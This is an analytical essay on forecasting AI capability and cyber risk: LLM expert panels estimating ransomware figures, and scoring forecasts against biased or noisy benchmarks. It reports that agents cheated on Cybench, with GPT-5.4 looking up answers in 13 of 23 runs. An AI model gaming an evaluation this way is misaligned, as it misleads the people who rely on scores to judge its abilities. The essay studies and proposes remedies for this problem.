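The models' explanations don't help to choose between their estimates. Both panels named the same obstacles, including police action and the limited capacity of the ransomware business, at about the same rate, but derived very different numbers from them. There is also no standard correction for LLM panels, since Sonnet 4.5's counts were generally lower than the human ones and Opus 4.1's were higher.

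#### One ransom, two meanings

The LLM panels also gave much lower ransom figures than the humans, and Lorenz and Fritz traced this difference to the starting figures. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% chance of payment and a ransom of $550,000 for victims who pay, but the question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, the question calls for 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Four of the five members of each LLM panel started from $165,000, while the humans used $550,000.

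The literal reading was reasonable but didn't fit the calculation, which already includes the chance that a victim pays as a separate quantity. Starting from $165,000 would therefore count non-paying victims twice.

Discussion made the Opus 4.1 panel's estimates worse. The only member that had used the higher figure treated its own estimate as an outlier because the others were far lower, and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. The corresponding member of the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the ransom with the chance of payment.

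When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every panel member started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, but Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median for the most capable AI. Rerunning a panel of simulated experts is easier than recalling nine busy people. But the researchers could compare these results with a human panel's, and the eight other attack types in the ransomware study have no human panel.

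### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to attacks?

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted held-out Cybench scores almost equally well, but their estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of 19. At least one of those estimates must be wrong by a factor of more than four. A model can therefore predict benchmark scores well and still be far off on the number of attacks.

This isn't surprising, because the two tasks require different knowledge. Knowing which models are strong is enough to predict a Cybench score, but predicting ransomware attacks also requires knowing about criminals, their victims and what each has to gain, none of which Cybench measures. Some of the human experts in the ransomware study thought the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical. LockBit, which supplies ransomware to criminal groups known as affiliates, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one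 bitcoin. Groups may also hold back from launching more attacks for fear of attracting the police. The ransom depends on what the victim can afford, and some companies refuse to pay as a matter of policy.

The harm from cyberattacks also depends on how defenders respond. The ransomware model leaves out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. An estimator could judge an AI's skill correctly and still overestimate the harm if companies patched their systems sooner.

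Lorenz and Fritz don't treat their tests as final proof. They recommend LLM panels only for estimating clearly specified quantities from evidence that the user supplies. They argue that users can recognise doubtful estimates because the panels disagree most on open-ended counts and on situations far from the baseline. To identify doubtful estimates, they trust the differences between models and between first-round answers more than the spread of a panel's final answers.

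That advice works for the number of attackers, where comparing GPT-5.1 with Opus 4.1 immediately reveals a problem, but it works less well for mistakes that models share. Most members of both panels chose the wrong ransom figure, $165,000, so someone comparing the two models would have seen broad agreement. The only sign of the error would have been the one member of each panel who disagreed. Models trained on much of the same text may share other mistakes about criminals that a clearer question wouldn't fix.

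Benchmark scores are useful for some parts of a cyber risk estimate. BountyBench includes tasks in which an agent breaks into a real web application, which is close to the first step of a ransomware attack. A higher score is direct evidence that the AI could help with that step. It is much weaker evidence of how many groups will attempt attacks, and almost no evidence of how much a victim will pay.

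### What could incident data check?

Records of real attacks could test some of these estimates, but the available data is poor. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers disclose little about their attacks, and usually only the successful ones, while victims often keep them secret or never notice them. Failed attempts are especially hard to count.

Lists of victims are therefore more useful for checking estimates of the number of successful attacks than estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds. A group that makes 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success has about 13 victims, as does a group that makes 100 attempts with a 12.8% chance. If AI doubled the number of attempts and halved the success rate, the number of victims wouldn't change.

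Even the number of victims per group is uncertain. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. If each affiliate is a whole group, the model's baseline of 13 victims per group per year is about four times too high. The researchers instead treated such figures as three or four victims per person. A group of ten would then have about 35 victims per year, which would make the baseline almost three times too low. Better records of who belongs to these groups would settle this.

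The baseline can also be checked against total ransom payments. It implies that the ten groups, with about 100 people in total, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. The researchers assume that about 3,000 people do this kind of work, so at the same rate all 3,000 would collect about $600 million. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, traced $813 million in payments in 2024. The figures are reasonably close, but errors in the separate quantities could cancel out, and ransoms are the smaller part of the estimated harm.

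A record of failed attempts would be much more informative. Suppose that insurers or a government agency recorded 1,000 attempts of this kind, including the failures. If each had an independent 6.4% chance of success, between 49 and 79 would normally succeed. A hundred successes would be strong evidence that the 6.4% estimate was too low.

All these checks concern the baseline, but the benchmarks are meant to help estimate how much AI changes it. That change is harder to find in incident data because ransomware varies greatly from year to year for other reasons. In one industry survey the researchers cite, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. Investigators would also need to know which attackers used AI and which model they used.

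A controlled trial avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers could give some people an AI model, have others work without one, and compare how often each group breaks into the same test network. Murray and colleagues would prefer such evidence where it is available, but note that these trials are expensive and can only test existing models. Trial results could replace expert judgement for several technical steps in the ransomware calculation, but they couldn't show how many criminals would take up ransomware or whether a company with locked files would pay.

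## How should a forecast be scored when the benchmark itself is imperfect?

A forecast can differ from a benchmark score because either the forecast or the score is wrong. Random errors in the benchmark score matter little when comparing forecasters over many questions, because on average they worsen every forecaster's results by the same amount. Bias, which pushes the benchmark score in one direction, can make a less accurate forecaster rank above a more accurate one.

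### Bias and random error

Let q be the true success rate, meaning the share of tasks that an agent would honestly solve, on average, under the conditions the forecast is about. The measured score is

y = q + b + e

where b is the bias and e is a random error that averages zero, has variance σ² and doesn't depend on the forecasts. Passes gained by cheating make b positive, while a poor scaffold makes it negative. Luck in a particular run belongs in e.

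A forecast p misses the measured score by (p − q − b) − e. Squaring this gives

(p − y)² = (p − q − b)² − 2e(p − q − b) + e²

The middle term averages zero because e does, and e² averages σ². The expected squared error is therefore

(p − q − b)² + σ²

The forecast doesn't appear in σ², so random error adds the same expected penalty for everyone. It cancels when we subtract one forecaster's expected squared error from another's:

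(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)² − 2b(p₁ − p₂)

The first two terms compare the forecasts with the true rate. The last term is the effect of bias, which helps the higher forecast when b is positive and the lower one when b is negative. Bias reverses the ranking if the midpoint of the two forecasts lies between q and q + b.

Suppose the true rate is 62%, two people forecast 60% and 70%, and the random error in the benchmark score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The forecast closer to the score wins, so the 60% forecast wins whenever the score is below 65%. Without bias, that happens about 77% of the time. If cheating adds 5 points to the score, the 70% forecast wins about 69% of the time, even though it is further from the true rate. Averaging 16 runs would cut the random error to 1 point but would not remove the bias, so the 70% forecast would then win about 98% of the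 time.

The cancellation also depends on squaring the errors. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that it holds only for squared error and a related family of measures called Bregman losses, which doesn't include absolute error. Suppose an agent's true rate is 90%, but a server fault in one run out of five lowers the score to 70%, while the other runs give 95%. The measured score still averages 90%, so it is unbiased.

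| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 8 points | 100 |
| 95% | 5 points | 125 |

The person who forecast the true rate exactly loses on absolute error but wins by 25 on squared error, the same gap as if there were no noise. Researchers often report absolute error for benchmark forecasts because it is easy to understand, but a small difference in absolute error between two forecasters may come from the shape of the noise.

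Random error also makes a good forecaster look worse than they are. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) describes a correction by the statistician Ferro that subtracts the variance of the measurement error from the forecaster's mean squared error. If a forecaster's typical miss is 5 points and the benchmark score's standard deviation is 4, the corrected figure is 25 − 16 = 9, a typical miss of 3 points. The correction doesn't change anyone's rank, and it works only if the testers know how noisy their score is, which they can't learn from a single run.

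### Two forecasts for GPT-5.4

The dreadnode audit of cheating on Cybench includes a case where the choice of which passes to count decides which of two forecasts is more accurate. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4 passed 10 of 23 tasks (43.5%), but only 2 of the 23 cleanly (8.7%). Suppose Ana had forecast 55% and Ben 20%. Ana would be closer if all passes counted, but Ben would be closer if only clean passes did. The table also includes the model's clean solves under the two prompts that told it not to cheat.

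| Outcome used | Score | Ana's miss | Ben's miss | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, no instruction | 43.5% | 11.5 points | 23.5 points | Ana |
| Clean solves, no instruction | 8.7% | 46.3 points | 11.3 points | Ben |
| Clean solves, standard prompt | 39.1% | 15.9 points | 19.1 points | Ana |
| Clean solves, severe prompt | 30.4% | 24.6 points | 10.4 points | Ben |

The halfway point between the forecasts is 37.5%, so Ben wins if the model solves 8 tasks or fewer and Ana wins if it solves 9 or more. The last two rows, which are the best evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do without cheating, fall on opposite sides of that point. They differ by only two tasks, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four.

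Ben's large win in the second row is therefore no more trustworthy than Ana's win in the first. GPT-5.4 cheated in 13 of the 23 runs without an instruction, and nobody knows how many of those tasks it could have solved honestly. If it could have solved about 8 tasks honestly in total, counting passes overstated its success rate by 9 percentage points, and counting only clean solves understated it by 26.

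### Which scores become public

If the outcome is the highest of many reported scores, its random error no longer averages zero, because the highest score usually belongs to an agent that was lucky as well as good. If ten agents all have a true success rate of 80% and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best measured score will average about 86%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the winner on that sample, and checked how much higher it scored there than on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points for the two models tied for first at 79.2%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated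 inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The inflation from luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If competition were equally close on a 40-task benchmark such as Cybench, the inflation would be about 3 points. Luck matters much less when one model is far ahead, as Claude Opus 4.5 was at the end of 2025, so it probably explains little of the 82% score that settled the AI Digest survey's question.

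Companies can add to the effect by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ratings were also the starting point for Pimpale and colleagues' Cybench forecast, so selective reporting can affect a forecast's inputs as well as its outcome.

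Repeated testing pushes record scores up even if nobody hides anything. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI companies, testers and customers. In the simulation, a new result replaces the published score only if it is higher, so a lucky score is never corrected downwards.

Missing results have the opposite effect. The AI Digest survey settled its question about RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, at 1.13, which Gemini 3 Pro scored on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. The median forecast of 1.1 may therefore have been too low, even though it was close to the settled score.

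Luck typically adds a few points to the record, but a company that withholds its best model's score can lower it by 20. Whether the record is too high or too low overall therefore depends on how many agents compete near the top and whether the strongest one has a published score.

If the question is about the highest published score, none of this is bias, because that score is the outcome being forecast. Forecasters should then allow for luck and for results being kept secret. If they lower a forecast because of secrecy, though, a reader may wrongly conclude that they have a low opinion of AI.

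### What a question should fix in advance

A forecasting question needs to specify the test conditions because seemingly minor choices can change a score by more than the gap between two forecasters' predictions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between two software interfaces to the same model.

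Whether an agent makes any progress can depend on its computing budget. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 of the seven steps on the Cooling Tower range with 10 million tokens, and 1.4 with 100 million. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can also end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, by shutting down the test environment during a brief surge in memory use.

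The right number of attempts depends on what the test represents. Binksmith and colleagues accepted up to ten attempts on Cybench but only one on SWE-bench Verified, where they refused to count a 71.7% result for o3 because it was the best of five. They reasoned that a software engineer can't see the hidden tests needed to pick the best of five answers. Companies also change their methods. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how OpenAI went from 64 answers per question for o1 to 8 for o3 on a mathematics test, and then seems to have dropped the method and added tools.

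A question also needs a rule for what happens if its source changes. OpenAI replaced its risk ratings in April 2025, while the survey's four questions about them were still open. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave two of the four unresolved, the one on persuasion and the one on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They later resolved the second as yes and left only the persuasion question unresolved. That may well have been the right decision, but forecasters couldn't have known in advance how the organisers would treat the new ratings.

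The person who resolves the forecasts may have colleagues among the forecasters. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project oversaw the survey's resolutions and chose the scoring method, so Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Three others from the project were listed by name. Detailed rules protect forecasters from a biased judge and also protect an honest judge from suspicion.

#### A vague question rewritten

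The question "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?" is not precise enough for a forecasting contest. The survey's rules on attempts, cost and contamination don't cover missing tasks. They bar internet access only if it gives the AI an unfair advantage over humans, so people could disagree about whether to count a score from an agent that looked up a write-up. The answer options on Manifold also skip from "75% to 85%" to "87.5% to 97.5%", so an average of 86% over several runs would fit none of them.

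A better version, written at the end of 2024, might ask: "What percentage of Cybench's 40 original tasks will the best of five companies' models solve without cheating, on average, when a named independent laboratory tests them in January 2026?" It would come with these rules:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | The most capable public model from each of five named companies on 31 December 2025, with its exact version |
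| Tasks | All 40 from August 2024. If a task can't run, the laboratory drops it for every model. If it drops more than two, the question is void. |
| Scaffold | One named public scaffold, with no internet access |
| Attempts | Six runs per task, with up to ten flag submissions in each. Two runs choose the best model, and the other four set its score. |
| Budget | $10 per run |
| Safeguards | On, as for ordinary customers. A refusal is a failure. |
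| Cheating | Reviewers who made no forecast check the records. The laboratory repeats a cheated run once, and a second cheated run is a failure. |
| Deadline | The laboratory publishes by 31 January 2026, or the question is void. |
| Saturation | If the score is 95% or higher, every forecast of at least 95% counts as exactly right. |

Choosing the winner with one set of runs and scoring it with another removes the inflation caused by lucky runs. Xu and colleagues used a similar method to check their correction, splitting by task instead of by run.

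The rule on safeguards suits a forecast about what ordinary customers can do. For a forecast about a stolen model, the laboratory would have to switch the safeguards off. Any forecast of progress beyond the 95% limit needs a second question on a harder benchmark.

Language models can help find gaps in such rules. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a model work through a checklist and grade a question as "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", depending largely on whether people could reasonably dispute the result. A question can get the top grade and still measure the wrong thing. "What number will Cybench's website show at noon on 31 December?" is almost impossible to dispute, but the number would include passes obtained by cheating.

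### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Bias from published or memorised answers | Outsiders can't check the score |
| Audited run records | Bias from cheating and faulty graders | Labour, and disputes over what counts as cheating |
| Repeated independent runs | Random error and selective reporting | Money, and possibly weaker elicitation |
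| Several benchmarks | Faults peculiar to one benchmark | A result that is harder to interpret |
| Scoring against a range | False confidence in one number | Fewer clear winners |

**Private tasks** don't remove the winner's luck, because that luck comes from sampling, not from leaked answers (a point made by Xu and colleagues). They also may not always make scores more informative. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, hiding the tasks and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulated companies and customers are invented, so this result is a reason to investigate real benchmarks, not evidence about them.

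Fresh tasks are another defence against leaked answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Testing agents on live systems would keep the tasks current, but it risks real damage and makes results hard to repeat or compare. They suggest combining a stable set of tasks with a changing one. Forecasts should be scored on the stable set, and the changing set can show whether a rise in the score reflects a more general improvement.

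Auditing takes a lot of work. The dreadnode audit covered about 168,000 messages, and the researchers read several hundred run records by hand to learn where their automated judge went wrong. Prevention may take less work. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose paying for an agent to attack the test environment before anyone uses it. They would treat the environment as secure if the agent hasn't broken in after spending, say, $10,000. A more capable agent might still get in later, so the test would need to be repeated as models improve.

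Repeated runs are affordable for a small benchmark. The rewritten question needs 1,200 runs (five models, 40 tasks, six runs each), which would cost at most $12,000 before repeats and staff time. Independent testers also make mistakes. Epoch AI found that some services hosting open models returned empty or cut-off answers, which lowered the models' scores. Testers also have to choose between a standard scaffold, which makes models comparable, and each company's best product, which better shows the most that AI can do.

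Averaging several benchmarks reduces error most when their faults are unrelated. If each of nine benchmarks has an independent bias that is typically 6 points in either direction, their average is typically off by 2 points. If agents cheat on all nine in the same way, averaging doesn't help. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into a general index of capabilities, and Metaculus has already asked forecasters to predict the index's highest value by 30 April 2026. The forecast was 164 and the result was 159, but it is hard to tell what a 5-point miss means in practice.

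**Scoring against a range** allows for uncertainty about the true rate. The simplest method gives zero error to any forecast inside the range. For GPT-5.4 without an instruction about cheating, the honest score could be anything from 2 to 15 tasks, or 9% to 65%, so Ana and Ben would tie. This is fair, but a range this wide makes it easy to look accurate.

Naveau and Bessac propose averaging the forecaster's score over the possible true values, weighted by how likely each one is. With squared error, the result is

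(p − m)² + v

where m is the average of the possible values and v is their variance. The variance is the same for everyone, so the winner is simply the forecaster closest to m. If every number of honest solves from 2 to 15 is equally likely, m is 37%, and Ben wins by 17 points to 18. But the standard deviation of the possible values is 17.5 points, so a one-point lead means almost nothing. The method makes that uncertainty visible, at the price of an argument about which values are likely.

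Fixing one fault can leave plenty of others. Caban gives an example in which a test loses 30% of its validity when researchers create the tasks, 20% when they simulate the setting and 25% when they judge the answers. If the losses are independent, 42% of the validity remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), and perfect judging would raise that only to 56%. Caban calls this a heuristic, and nobody can yet measure all three losses, but it is a good reason to identify the largest fault before fixing any. On Cybench, where cheating was common among agents with web access, isolating the sandbox should come before adding more runs.

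### The case for a simple public number

Each of these remedies requires someone to make a judgement, and forecasters who lose will dispute it. Reviewers can disagree about whether a fruitless web search is cheating, and statisticians can disagree about which true values are likely. Organisers can use a published score for free, and anyone can look it up. If forecasters know beforehand that this score will settle the question, they can allow for its faults, and nobody can change the method afterwards to favour a particular forecaster.

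This is a strong argument for using the published number to decide who wins a contest, but a much weaker one when people use the result as evidence about who understands AI. Ana could beat Ben on passes because she foresaw how good GPT-5.4 would be or because she foresaw that it would look up the answers, and we can't tell which from the published number.

Organisers can get most of both benefits by settling the question on the simple number and publishing an audited number beside it, with the rules for both fixed in advance. If the same forecaster wins on both, disputes about the audit don't matter. If the two numbers give different winners, as they do for GPT-5.4, the winner on the simple number can keep the prize, but the result is poor evidence that either forecaster judged the model's skill better.
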